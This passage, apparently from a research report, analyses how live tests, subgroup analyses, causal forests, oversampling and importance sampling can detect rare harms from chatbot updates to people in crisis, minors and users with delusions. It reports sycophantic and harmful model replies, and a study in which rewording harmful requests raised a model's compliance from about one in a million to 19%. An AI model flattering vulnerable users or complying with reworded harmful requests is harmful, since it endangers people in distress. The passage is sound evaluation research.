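Missed cases reduce the number of users in the comparison, but the loss is small when recall is 90%. A greater danger is bias, because the missed users may differ from the ones the detector finds. A person who hints at suicide or writes in a private code is harder to detect, and a model may also give that person worse replies. A live test could then find no harm among the flagged users even if the new model was responding badly to the users the detector missed.

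The audit of 20,000 Ash conversations described earlier offers rare evidence on missed cases in real use. Stamatis and colleagues had a language model judge each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Clinicians read only the conversations that the judge flagged and Ash's safety classifier did not, and found the 80 missed cases. Even if all 456 conversations that both systems flagged were real cases, the classifier caught at most 85% of the real cases the judge found.

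Ash itself gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed cases. The other three concerned self-injury, and one involved only an ambiguous abbreviation at the end of the conversation. In another, Ash got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no hotline.

Stamatis and colleagues report this as a failure rate of 0.38%, or three in 800. The 800 are all the conversations the judge flagged, including 264 that clinicians found to be false alarms. Among real cases, the failure rate is between 0.6% and 3.8%, depending on how many of the 456 unreviewed conversations were real. The upper figure is ten times the published rate, though both ends of the range are low for a chatbot that talks to many people in distress. The sample also includes only users who agreed to share their data, and they may trust the product more than others do.

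The random sample of 600 conversations that clinicians read to estimate prevalence was also used to check the judge. The judge flagged all six real cases and five false ones, so its recall was 100% and its precision 55%. With six cases, the confidence interval for recall is 54% to 100%. Precision depends on how common such content is, and on Ash it appears in about 1% of conversations. At a prevalence of 0.07%, the same judge's precision would be about 8%.

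### Parental alerts

The Youth AI Safety Institute tried to measure missed cases from outside in its test of parental alerts, described earlier. Its testers played four invented teenagers, including a 14-year-old asking for a plan to end her life and a 13-year-old who wanted to cut herself more deeply. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and were explicit from the first few exchanges, yet no parent received an alert.

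OpenAI objected that many accounts had not finished linking, which it told the institute takes about three hours. Some of the more than a dozen accounts had passed that mark and others had not. The objection depends on how many had not, and the institute didn't publish that number.

That number determines how strong the evidence is. If twelve accounts had passed three hours, a system that sends alerts in more than 22% of such conversations would be unlikely to have sent none. If only four had, a system that sends alerts in about half of them could plausibly have sent none.

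In other tests that ran for weeks, the institute received four alerts. Two came before the teen version launched, one three hours and the other three days after the first crisis message. The other two came after the launch, within an hour of the relevant tests. The institute concludes that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. The results are consistent with that, but also with a detector that misses most explicit messages and happened to catch a few of the hundreds these accounts sent.

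A missing alert could mean that the detector missed the message, or that it flagged the message but the case didn't meet OpenAI's threshold for telling a parent. OpenAI may have deliberately set that threshold high, since a false alarm could expose a teenager to an angry or abusive parent. In a live test, the developer needs only the detector's result, which could be more accurate than the alerts suggest. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* includes among its open questions how often the system fails to send an alert when it should.

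Detecting that a user is a minor takes even longer. Over a week, the institute's testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults. They mentioned puberty and middle-school homework and eventually stated that they were 13, but ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teen version. OpenAI told Axios that its age prediction deliberately combines several signals and can take up to two weeks. A one-week live test could therefore end before the system has identified the test's new teenage users.

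### Correcting automated labels with human ones

The best remedy for a biased grader is to have people grade a random subsample of replies in each arm. The developer compares their grades with the automated ones and uses the average gap to correct the automated result for the whole arm:

corrected rate = automated rate for all replies + (human rate − automated rate) in the subsample

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. In the earlier example of a gentler model, the automated rates were 22% for the old model and 21.25% for the new one. In a large enough subsample, people would find rates 12 points lower than the grader's for the old model and 6.25 points lower for the new one. The corrected rates are 10% and 15%, so the comparison now shows the harm. The method works because the developer corrects each arm separately and doesn't have to assume that the grader errs equally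 in both.

A good automated grader greatly reduces the number of replies that people need to grade. Suppose that each arm has 8 million users, of whom 5,600 are affected, and that the grader is wrong about 2% of replies. People would need to grade only about 140 replies per arm to detect the rise from 10% to 15%, compared with 683 without the grader. With the grader that is wrong 10% to 15% of the time, they would need to grade about 740. Its errors vary more than the harmful responses do, so the developer would do better to ignore it. A refined version of the method avoids the extra grading by giving a poor grader less weight.

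The method reduces the number of human labels needed but not the number of users. If an arm contains only 70 affected users, the test has only about 14% power, even with perfect grades for all of them. The corrected result also depends on the human grades, so clinicians who agree 74% of the time have to settle their disagreements first. They shouldn't know which model wrote a reply, because they may also prefer the gentler one.

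Errors in detection are harder to correct in this way. People can easily remove false alarms by reading the flagged conversations, but they have to read unflagged ones to find missed cases, and in the first example only about one unflagged user in 14,000 is a missed case. At a prevalence of 0.07%, the 600 random conversations that worked well for Stamatis and colleagues would contain, on average, fewer than one real case. Choosing conversations less randomly can help, but the analysis then needs weights to correct for the selection.

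### How much people can read

Human review has already proved to be a bottleneck, even at a small company. In September 2025, clinicians auditing Ash reviewed every conversation that the classifier had missed and the judge had flagged in at least one of its four runs. This produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with, so Stamatis and colleagues required three flags out of four for the December sample. The number of conversations to review fell from 276 to 68, but the stricter rule may also have hidden some real cases.

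The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, a small trained team reviews the conversations of users who appear to be planning to hurt someone else, and can ban accounts.

Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports from leaked documents that OpenAI also has people read users' prompts, including ones with sensitive personal information, to improve its models. Ferreira (2026), in *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, puts the number of contractors doing this in the hundreds.

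Reading every flagged conversation would be impractical. The detector in the example would flag 4.5 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users each week. If reviewing each person's flagged conversations took five minutes, OpenAI would need more than 9,000 full-time reviewers.

If people remove the false alarms and grade the remaining replies correctly, a live test needs about 1.1 million users per arm and flags about 12,000 users across both arms. Reviewing each flagged user for five minutes takes about 1,000 hours, or six weeks for a team of four. For a company with hundreds of contractors already reading chats, this is a modest amount of work compared with exposing another seven million users per arm to a model that may be harmful. Finding enough reviewers with clinical training is harder, as is justifying to users in crisis that strangers will read what they wrote.

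## Can subgroup analysis show which users a new model harms?

Subgroup analysis can show that a new model harms a particular group if the developer chose that group before the test and enrolled enough of its members. It is much worse at discovering a harmed group nobody had thought of. Automated searches tend to miss a group as small as 0.07% of users, and a developer who checks enough groups by hand will find some that seem worse off just by chance.

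### The effect on one kind of user

Every user in a live test has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the result with the new model, and Y(0), the result with the old one. The developer observes only one of them, because each user gets only one model, and so can't measure the effect on any individual. But the developer can estimate the average effect among users who share some characteristics x, such as having shown signs of mania in the month before the test. Athey and Imbens (2015), in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, define this conditional average treatment effect as

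τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Here E is the expected value, and the vertical bar means "among users with". In the first section's example of 10,000 users, the conditional effect was +1 point for most people and −50 for the seven users the new model served badly. Assignment is random within each group as well as overall, so the developer can estimate τ(x) by comparing the arms only among users with characteristics x.

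### Do two groups respond differently?

An interaction test checks whether a new model affects one group differently from another. The developer subtracts the effect in one group from the effect in the other and compares the difference with its standard error.

It is a mistake to test each group separately and conclude that the groups differ because only one result is significant. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists this mistake among the likely reasons why so many interaction studies seem to succeed. In a live test, researchers who did this would often conclude that a model affects only ordinary users, because a sample of seventy people in crisis rarely produces a significant result, even if the model affects them just as much as everyone else.

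Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, calculated how much more data it takes to detect an interaction, which is a difference in effect between groups, than to detect an average effect. With N users split evenly between two arms, the standard error of the average effect is 2σ/√N. If the users also fall into two equal groups, the interaction compares four averages of N/4 users each, and its standard error is 4σ/√N, twice as large. Gelman assumes that the interaction is half the size of the average effect, so it lies only a quarter as many standard errors from zero, and detecting it takes 4² = 16 times as many users. A test with 80% power for the average effect has only 10% power for this interaction.

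Gelman (2023) explained in a follow-up that the factor of 16 depends heavily on the assumption that the interaction is half the size of the average effect. If the effect is 25 in one group and 15 in the other, the average is 20, the interaction is 10, and the factor is 16. If the effects are 30 and 10, the factor falls to 4, and if they are 40 and 0, estimating the interaction takes no more data than estimating the average effect. The calculation also assumes that the groups have equal size and equal variance.

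Vulnerable users make up far less than half of the people in a test. If a group makes up a share p of users, the standard error of the interaction is 1/√(p(1 − p)) times that of the average effect. This multiplier is 2 for p = 0.5, as in Gelman's calculation, but about 38 for p = 0.0007. Detecting an interaction half the size of the average effect would then take about 5,700 times as many users as detecting the average effect, instead of 16 times as many.

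For a serious harm, though, the interaction is probably much more than half the size of the average effect. In the first section's example, the two groups' effects differ by 51 points, while the average effect is 0.96 points. If scores vary equally in both groups, detecting that interaction takes only about half as many users as detecting the average effect. A catastrophic harm to very few people can therefore be easy to detect if the developer knows which group to check.

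When a group is this small, almost all of the uncertainty in an interaction test comes from the group itself, so the test needs practically the same number of affected users as a test of the effect within the group. For a safety decision, the effect within the group is usually the better choice, because an interaction can exist without any harm. This happens, for example, if a new model helps most people and leaves people in crisis no better or worse off.

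### Checking many groups

Suppose two models are equally good for everyone, and a developer compares them in 20 independent subgroups at the 5% level. Each comparison has a 95% chance of showing no significant difference, so the chance that all 20 do is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, and the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. Some false positives will look like improvements, but the chance that at least one group appears significantly worse off under the new model is still 40%.

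A test can easily exceed twenty comparisons. Dividing three vulnerable groups into free and paying users and into four languages makes 24. Groups that overlap are not independent, but this usually lowers the 64% chance of at least one false positive only somewhat.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 subgroups, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.0025. In the main example, where the rate of harmful responses to people with signs of psychosis or mania rises from 10% to 15%, this threshold raises the number of users needed per arm from 970,000 to about 1.9 million.

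That is a serious drawback when missing a harm is worse than investigating a false alarm. A developer could reasonably choose three vulnerable groups in advance and not correct for multiple comparisons among them, accepting a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. Any other group that looks worse off can be a reason to run a new test. If the original result was due to chance, the new test has only a 2.5% chance of showing a significant harm to the same group.

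### Causal trees and forests

Choosing groups in advance won't reveal a harm that nobody expected. Athey and Imbens proposed causal trees to search automatically for groups that respond differently. The algorithm considers many ways of dividing all users in two, such as by whether they write mostly after midnight. For each division, it compares the arms within each group to estimate the effect there. It keeps the division that best separates different effects, then repeats the search within each group. The final groups are the leaves of the tree, and the estimated effect for a leaf is the difference between the arms among its users.

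A search like this finds differences due to chance as well as real ones. If an algorithm splits a group only when the observed difference exceeds some threshold, the differences that pass will be larger on average than the true ones. Athey and Imbens therefore recommend honest estimation, in which the developer uses a random half of the data to choose the groups and the other half to estimate the effects. Ordinary confidence intervals are then valid for these groups because the second half wasn't used to choose them.

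Replacing a few users can change a single tree a lot. *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (Wager and Athey, 2015) averages many trees into a causal forest, growing each one on a different random subsample of users. Each subsample is randomly split in half, with one half used to choose groups and the other to estimate effects, so a user who helps choose the groups in one tree can help estimate the effects in another. The average gives an estimated effect for any combination of characteristics, with a confidence interval.

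Honest estimation leaves less data for finding the groups because it reserves some for estimating the effects. Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Honesty in Causal Forests*, compared forests with and without honest estimation on 7,500 benchmark datasets and found that honest forests could need up to 27% more data to reach the same accuracy. They argue against using honest estimation by default, but found that it works reasonably well when differences in effect are small or hard to detect. Harm to a rare group is hard to detect, and an exaggerated estimate could block a good model, so honest estimation seems worth the extra data here.

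### How a forest can miss 0.07% of users

A causal forest has trouble with very small groups even if the developer supplies a perfect flag for each affected user. In the version that Hou and Fernández-Loría describe, the score for dividing a group into parts of n₁ and n₂ users is

n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)² × (τ₁ − τ₂)²

where τ₁ and τ₂ are the estimated effects in the two parts. The first factor is 0.25 for an even division but only 0.0007 for one that separates 0.07% of users from the rest. To get the same score, the small group's effect has to differ from everyone else's by 19 times as much. A difference of 0.19 standard deviations for people with signs of psychosis would count for about as much as a difference of 0.01 between phone and desktop users.

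This weighting is poorly suited to safety because it gives a serious harm little weight when few people suffer it. It makes sense if the aim is to predict effects accurately for the average user.

The software may also prevent a split on the flag. By default, grf, a widely used package for causal forests, rejects any split that leaves less than 5% of a group on one side. Because the flag marks only 0.07% of users, splitting all users on it would leave one side about 70 times too small. The forest could still separate these users if it first split on other characteristics, such as very long sessions at night, until at least 5% of the remaining group had the flag. But the algorithm would have to choose each of those earlier splits because of the difference in effect that split itself showed.

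Otherwise, affected users stay in a leaf with many others, and the forest assigns them the leaf's average effect. Suppose a leaf contains 5% of all users, including everyone with signs of psychosis or mania, who make up 1.4% of the leaf. If the new model lowers their scores by 0.1 standard deviations and raises everyone else's by 0.01, the leaf's average effect is a gain of about 0.008. The forest's estimate for the harmed users would then be a small benefit.

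A developer can lower the 5% limit, but the groups may then be too small to trust. In a test with 100,000 users per arm, about 140 people across both arms are affected. With the defaults listed in grf's *Causal forest*, each tree uses half of all users and chooses its splits with half of those. About 35 affected people would help choose the splits, 17 or 18 from each arm. At harmful response rates of 10% and 15% in the two arms, they would receive only four or five harmful responses in total.

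Loosening the limit also produces false discoveries. In *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects*, Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu (2025) proved that ordinary causal trees often split off a handful of users at the edge of a group even when the treatment affects everyone equally. The estimates for these users can stay poor however large the test is, even while the average accuracy across all users looks good. Honest estimation does not solve this, and requiring larger leaves can merge people whose effects really differ. Forests are therefore better suited to looking for harm in fairly large groups, such as the heaviest 10% of users, than in a group of 0.07%.

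### Choosing a group in advance or pooling many groups

For the rarest groups, it is better to write down the group, the metric and the analysis before the test, then estimate the effect from that group's data alone. This avoids the forest's bias toward large groups and the temptation to report whichever group gives the most striking result. However, the developer still needs about 683 affected users per arm in the main example, and learns nothing about groups it did not name in advance.

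A hierarchical model estimates the effects for many groups together and pulls each estimate toward their common average. Groups with little data move furthest. In a simple version, the model multiplies a group's observed departure from the average by

v / (v + s²)

where s is the standard error of the group's estimate and v is the variance of the true effects between groups.

Suppose the new model's effect on the rate of harmful responses averages zero across many groups, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so v is 4. With 70 affected users per arm, the standard error in the main example is 5.6 points, and the multiplier is 4 / (4 + 31), or 0.11. If the true rise is 5 points and the test measures it exactly, the hierarchical model reduces the estimate to 0.6 points. Its 95% interval runs from −3.1 to +4.3 points, which excludes the true value. With 5,600 affected users per arm,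 the multiplier is 0.91 and the estimate is 4.6 points.

Pooling is useful for groups that probably respond alike, such as users in neighboring countries, because it reduces the false alarms that come from checking many groups. It is risky for people with delusions, because most groups' mild reactions to a new model are weak evidence about how it affects them. A developer who pools this group with others should choose comparable groups, such as people with similar symptoms in earlier live tests, and also publish the estimate without pooling.

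### When the model changes who is in the group

Comparing how often replies were harmful in only those conversations where a user expressed a delusion can make a worse model look better. Suppose each arm of the test has a million users, 700 of whom have delusions. Of these, 400 talk about them openly to any chatbot, while the other 300 are more guarded and mention them only to a warm one. The new model is warmer and gives harmful replies more often to both groups. But the guarded users have milder delusions, which any model handles better, so including their conversations can bring the new model's overall rate of harmful replies below the old model's.

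| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Open users who mention a delusion | 400 | 400 |
| Harmful replies to them | 80 (20%) | 96 (24%) |
| Guarded users who mention a delusion | 0 | 300 |
| Harmful replies to them | None | 18 (6%) |
| All harmful replies | 80 of 400 (20%) | 114 of 700 (16%) |

The new model gives harmful replies to 34 more people, yet the rate of harmful replies in conversations about delusions falls from 20% to 16%. The two rates aren't comparable because the new model's group includes 300 people whose counterparts in the other arm didn't talk about their delusions. Statisticians call this selection after treatment. Athey and Imbens rule it out by assuming that the treatment can't affect the characteristics used to form subgroups. That assumption fails here because the model can affect what users say during the test.

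Dividing the number of harmful replies by all one million users in each arm reveals the increase from 80 to 114, but doesn't show why it happened. In this example, 16 of the extra harmful replies come from worse answers to open users, and 18 come from guarded users who would otherwise not have raised the subject. The developer might fix the worse answers by retraining the model, while the 18 harmful replies to guarded users may be acceptable if most guarded users benefit from talking.

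The developer can compare similar users in both arms by defining the group by what users wrote before the test, as earlier sections recommended. This excludes new users and anyone whose crisis begins during the test, who could be a large share of those affected. In Bergson and colleagues' hospital study, more than half of the patients whose psychosis had been worsened by chatbots were in their first psychotic episode. If half of the affected users had shown no earlier signs, the test in the main example would need about 1.9 million users per arm instead of 970,000. The group would also include people who have since recovered, and their ordinary conversations would dilute the result.

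Alternatively, the developer can use each person's first message in the test, which they write before seeing a reply from either arm. This method includes new users but misses delusions that emerge later. Someone may start with a question about physics and become convinced of a great discovery 200 messages later, partly because of the model's replies. The first messages of later conversations are less reliable, since a flattering reply on Monday may affect what the user writes on Tuesday.

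A developer could combine earlier behavior with the first message to include more people. Neither definition covers a delusion that the new model helps to create. To detect such delusions, the developer has to count new delusions among all users in each arm and accept the lower power.

### Crisis messages that go to another model

By October 2025, OpenAI was rerouting sensitive conversations to safer models. This may well protect users, but it complicates a live test. If the router sends crisis messages in both arms to the same safer model, that model writes most of the replies that matter for measuring harm, and the two models under test will look nearly identical.

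If the router catches 90% of the relevant messages and 5% of the safer model's replies are harmful, the measured rates in the main example would be 5.5% and 6% instead of 10% and 15%. Detecting that difference would take about 49 million users per arm. Grading only the messages the router missed would restore the five-point difference, but the test would still need 9.8 million users per arm to include enough of them. The missed messages are also likely to be subtler, and if the router's input includes the whole conversation, the tested model's replies can affect which messages the router catches.

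The comparison with routing is the right one for judging whether the whole product is safe, because users will get the router too, but it is weak evidence about the new model itself. A model that looks harmless in such a test could do damage if the router failed, or if another company used the model without one. The safer model may also take over only after the new model has encouraged a false belief for an hour. Developers who publish live test results should therefore report what share of the graded replies the tested model wrote.

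### Minors and inferred age

Minors should be easier to study as a group than people with delusions, because a new model can't change whether a user is under 18. But the developer usually has to infer which users are minors. ChatGPT's age prediction uses how long an account has existed, when the person is active, usage patterns and stated age, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, it also uses the general topics that people discuss, and its predictions can change over time.

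A new model can change usage patterns and topics, and therefore who counts as a minor. If a more playful model keeps adults chatting late about video games, the age-prediction system may move some of them to the teen version during the test. The developer should therefore group users by their predicted age from the day before the test began. People who use ChatGPT without logging in have no account history to base a prediction on, and the Youth AI Safety Institute has asked how well OpenAI detects teens among them.

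The age predictions are wrong in both directions. At times the system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. At that rate, it would misclassify about 12 million of the roughly 100 million users under 18 each week. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults being placed in the teen version. OpenAI deliberately makes this second error more likely by applying the teen protections when it is unsure of someone's age.

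False alarms are a much smaller problem when looking for minors than when looking for psychosis, because minors are not rare. One hundred million minors would be an eighth of ChatGPT's weekly users in October 2025. If the system flags 88% of minors and wrongly flags 3% of adults (an invented figure), 81% of flagged users are minors. The detector in the previous section's example had a precision of only 11%. Minors' share of users is also larger than the 5% guessed earlier, which makes harm to suicidal minors easier to detect. If minors show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent as often as other users do, the test needs about 3.6 million users per arm instead of the 9 million estimated from that guess.

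The minors whom the system misses are the bigger problem. They use the adult version without the teen protections, and an analysis of flagged minors doesn't show how the new model treats them. In the example, they would make up fewer than 2% of people in the adult version, so harm to them would barely change the average for its users.

Better predictions would require more intrusive monitoring. Adults who want to leave the teen version may have to send a selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside company. OpenAI says Persona deletes them within seven days, but TechRadar reports that some users see this as an invasion of privacy. Inferring someone's mental state is more intrusive still, and a person whom the system wrongly flags as delusional can't correct the mistake with an ID.

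The best remedy for selection after treatment increases the harm to privacy, because the developer has to record signs of mental illness before the test starts. Flagging users from their first messages alone requires less history. The developer can also limit the harm by storing the flags separately from users' names, using the flags only for the comparison, and deleting them afterwards. Even with these protections, a developer can't check whether a model harms people with psychosis without trying to work out which users have it.

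### What published tests could detect

OpenAI's live test results on GPT-5's sycophancy, described earlier, are a published subgroup analysis because they cover free and paying users separately. Their power is unknown without sample sizes, but a difference between the two groups' reductions is much harder to detect than the reduction within one group. If 10% of GPT-4o's replies were sycophantic in both groups, detecting the 69% reduction among free users would take roughly 200 graded replies per arm. Showing that the 75% reduction among paying users was larger would take roughly 51,000 replies per arm from each group.

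Randomized trials with recruited participants can follow people more closely, but they are far too small to study rare groups. The month-long trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described earlier, assigned 981 people to different ways of using ChatGPT. Even a simpler trial that split 981 people between two conditions could reliably detect only average effects of about 0.18 standard deviations or more. A difference in effect between two equal groups, such as men and women, would have to be at least about 0.36 standard deviations to be detected as reliably. If participants resembled ChatGPT's users in general, one or two would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, and there would be an even chance that nobody showed signs of psychosis or mania.

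The Youth AI Safety Institute's before-and-after comparison of ChatGPT's replies can't isolate the effect of the teen settings because it lacked random assignment, though the institute calls it a natural experiment. OpenAI also updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026, the month the teen version launched, so the model change may have caused part of the drop in hotline referrals. OpenAI could test this by giving the teen settings to a random half of its test accounts and sending both halves the same prompts in the same week.

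## What does deliberate oversampling of high-risk conversations gain and distort?

A random sample of 10,000 users contains about seven people with signs of psychosis or mania, so reviewers spend almost all their time labeling people who are not affected. If they mostly label users whom an automated detector has flagged, they can find about 900 affected users with the same 10,000 labels. But this oversampled group doesn't resemble the product's users in general. The developer can correct for that only if it knows how likely each user was to be sampled.

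A developer can oversample conversations for reviewers to label, prompts for testing a model, or people to enroll in a live test. Only the live test changes which model anyone talks to, so enrolling more vulnerable people exposes more of them to a model that may be worse.

### Labels for flagged users

The earlier detector, with 90% recall and 99.5% specificity, flags 0.56% of users, and 11% of the flagged users are affected. The developer divides users into two strata (groups sampled separately), flagged and unflagged, and randomly draws 8,000 users from the first and 2,000 from the second.

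| Stratum | Share of users | Users labeled | Affected users found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.56% | 8,000 | 895 |
| Not flagged | 99.44% | 2,000 | 0.14 |

Oversampling makes better use of labels, but it doesn't increase the number of flagged users in the test. An arm of 100,000 users has only 563 flagged ones, and it takes about 1.42 million users to produce 8,000.

### Weighting the sample back

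Affected users make up 9% of this sample, about 128 times their true share. To undo the distortion, the developer divides each case by the chance of selecting it:

estimated prevalence = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ / aᵢ

Here N is the number of users in the test, and the sum runs over the labeled users. For user i, yᵢ is 1 if the person is affected and 0 otherwise, and aᵢ is the chance that the developer selected them. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, or the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

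In a test with 1.42 million users, reviewers label every flagged user, so the probability that a flagged user is labeled, aᵢ, is 1. They label one in 707 of the other users, so each affected user they find in that group counts as 707 people.

The estimator is correct on average, but no single sample here can give the true prevalence of 0.07%. In 87% of samples, reviewers find no affected users among the 2,000, and the estimate is 895 / 1.42 million, or 0.063%. In another 12%, they find exactly one, which raises the estimate by 0.05 percentage points to 0.113%.

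A reviewer's mistake has the same effect. If reviewers wrongly mark one in 1,000 unflagged users as affected, they will find two false cases on average, and the estimate will rise to 0.16%. A second reviewer should therefore check every case found among unflagged users, which takes little work because there are so few such cases.

Finding no affected users in a sample of unflagged users is not very informative either. By the rule of three, up to 0.15% of unflagged users could still be affected. At that upper limit, the detector would be missing 70% of affected users instead of 10%.

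### Dividing the labeling budget

For estimating prevalence, 8,000 flagged and 2,000 unflagged users is a poor split. The estimate is most precise when the number of labels in each stratum is proportional to

W × √(p(1 − p))

where W is the stratum's share of all users and p is the share of its members who are affected. This rule is called Neyman allocation. The flagged stratum scores 0.0018 and the unflagged one 0.0083, so only about 1,750 of the 10,000 labels should go to flagged users.

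| Labels for flagged / unflagged users | Affected users found | Standard error of the prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 56 / 9,944 (random sample) | 7 | 0.026 points |
| 8,000 / 2,000 | 895 | 0.019 points |
| 1,750 / 8,250 | 196 | 0.010 points |

The 8,000/2,000 split finds 128 times as many affected users as a random sample, but measures prevalence only as precisely as a random sample twice the size. Almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from affected users the detector missed. The developer has to guess their number to apply the rule, so it makes sense to label a small pilot sample first.

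The 8,000/2,000 split is, by contrast, close to ideal for comparing two models. With 8,000 flagged users labeled in each arm, reviewers find about 895 affected people per arm. If the old model gives harmful responses to 10% of them and the new model to 15%, that is about 90 people in the old model's arm and 134 in the new model's. The test has 89% power to detect this difference, provided that the labels and grades are correct.

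Weighting could make this comparison misleading. If reviewers happened to find one harmful response among the 2,000 unflagged users in the old model's arm, it would count as 707 harmful responses, and the old model would appear far more dangerous than the new one. It is better to compare the models among flagged users only, state that the result covers only people the detector can find, and report the unflagged sample separately as a check on the detector.

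Adding a third stratum makes the prevalence estimate more stable. Suppose a looser setting of the detector flags another 5% of users, and they include four fifths of the cases that the stricter setting missed. The best split of the 10,000 labels gives about 2,400 to these users and lowers the standard error from 0.010 to 0.007 percentage points. Each case found among them adds only 0.002 percentage points to the estimate, so a single label changes it much less.

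Reviewing sampled conversations intrudes on users' privacy. The best split for measuring prevalence requires strangers to read the conversations of 8,250 people who have shown no detectable sign of a crisis.

### Sampling a model's rare replies

The same weighting can make prompt tests more efficient. A chatbot's replies are partly random, so a model may answer the same message well 9,999 times and harmfully once. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When it generated 10,000 random replies to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

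Drawing 10,000 replies per request is expensive. If the probability of a harmful reply is one in 10,000, a sample of 500 contains none 95% of the time. Importance sampling avoids this by drawing replies from an altered version of the model that produces harmful ones more often. A grader marks each reply, and the researchers correct for the alteration with

estimated probability = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

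where k is the number of replies and h(xᵢ) is 1 if reply i is harmful and 0 if not. The original model would write that reply with probability p(xᵢ), and the altered one with probability q(xᵢ).

Suppose that 250 of 500 replies from the altered model are harmful, and that the original model is on average 5,000 times less likely to write them. The estimate is then (250 / 5,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. The developer set the selection chances in the labeling example, but here it can calculate them because a language model assigns a probability to every word it writes.

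Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. Overall, their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The method also worked for sycophancy, which they tested on two of the models with 20 harmless but leading questions. It helped most where bad replies were rarest.

The evidence is weaker for the rarest replies because the brute-force estimates used only 10,000 replies per request. If a harmful reply has a probability of one in 10,000, a sample of that size contains only one on average, so the estimate is a poor standard for judging another method. The researchers acknowledge that their brute-force estimates are noisy for replies this rare.

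Importance sampling also has the same weakness as the 2,000 unflagged users. If the original model sometimes fails in a way that the altered one rarely does, 500 replies will probably include no such failure, and the estimate will be too low. If one does appear, it will get a very large weight. To limit this problem, the researchers kept the altered model close to the original and chose the version they expected to give the least noisy estimates.

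A precise estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to the next. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, the probability of compliance sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would comply rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most effective rewording. A developer therefore needs many different prompts as well as many replies.

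The researchers also used the estimates for some prompts to predict the worst result among others. If F(t) is the share of prompts whose probability of a harmful reply is at most t, the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a probability above t is 1 − F(t)ⁿ. The predictions worked well when they estimated F from 30% of the reworded requests and tested it on the rest. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every original request must have had versions in both parts, and messages from real users would be a harder test.

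The method is still unproven for conversations about delusions or suicide. The experiments covered single messages and models that do not reason before answering. In a longer conversation, the developer would also have to simulate the user, and the importance weights would multiply from one turn to the next, making the estimate noisier. The method requires access to the model's parameters, so developers can use it on their own models, but outside researchers can't use it on ChatGPT.

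A few hundred ordinary replies are enough to measure a failure rate of 10% or 15% without importance sampling. Importance sampling is useful for severe failures that are much rarer. Even a failure rate of one in 10,000 would mean 120 harmful replies a week if the 1.2 million people who showed signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week each received one relevant reply.

### What a hard test set can measure

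Developers more often oversample prompts by collecting conversations that existing models handle badly. Detecting a rise in failures from 10% to 15% then takes about 683 test conversations per model, compared with 970,000 users per arm in a live test. However, a model that fails in 15% of these hard conversations may fail in only a tiny share of real ones.

OpenAI's October 2025 results show how much the choice of conversations matters. The company measured the same update to GPT-5 in three ways:

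| Subject | Failures on hard conversations | Relative fall | Estimated fall in real use | Fall found by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | About 80% | 42% |

For psychosis, the rise in compliance from 27% to 92% and the 65% figure both compare the October model with the August 15 version of GPT-5, but they use different conversations. The rise in compliance was measured on test conversations that OpenAI chose because they were likely to produce bad replies. The 65% figure comes from actual use, though OpenAI limited it to "challenging conversations".

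Both figures can be right. Suppose that a tenth of the relevant conversations in actual use were as hard as the test set, so the failure rate there fell from 73% to 8%. If the rate in the other nine tenths fell only from 6% to 4% (invented figures), the overall rate would fall from 12.7% to 4.4%, a 65% reduction. In that case, most affected users would have seen only a modest improvement.

For suicide and self-harm, the 65% also reflects additional safeguards that OpenAI introduced with the new model, so it doesn't measure how much the model itself improved.

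The clinicians' 39% is relative to GPT-4o and is based on 677 replies. If the 39% and the test set's 89% came from the same conversations and standard, the August model would have failed 5.5 times as often as GPT-4o. Such a large deterioration seems unlikely, so the conversations or standards probably also differed, or the automated grader was biased, as an earlier section discussed.

Even two hard test sets on nearly the same subject can give different results. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the failure rate for conversations about self-harm intent fell from 12.6% to 6.7%, a reduction of 47%. The self-harm test in the table showed a 61% reduction.

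Choosing conversations because earlier models failed on them can also favor the new model. For example, if the old model always fails when users mention surveillance, the new one always fails when they mention religion, and the two subjects are equally common, the models are equally bad overall. But on a test set made from the old model's failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one 100%. OpenAI builds such tests around cases where its existing models did not yet give ideal replies, so some of the improvement in its scores may come from this effect. A developer can reduce this bias by collecting failures from both models.

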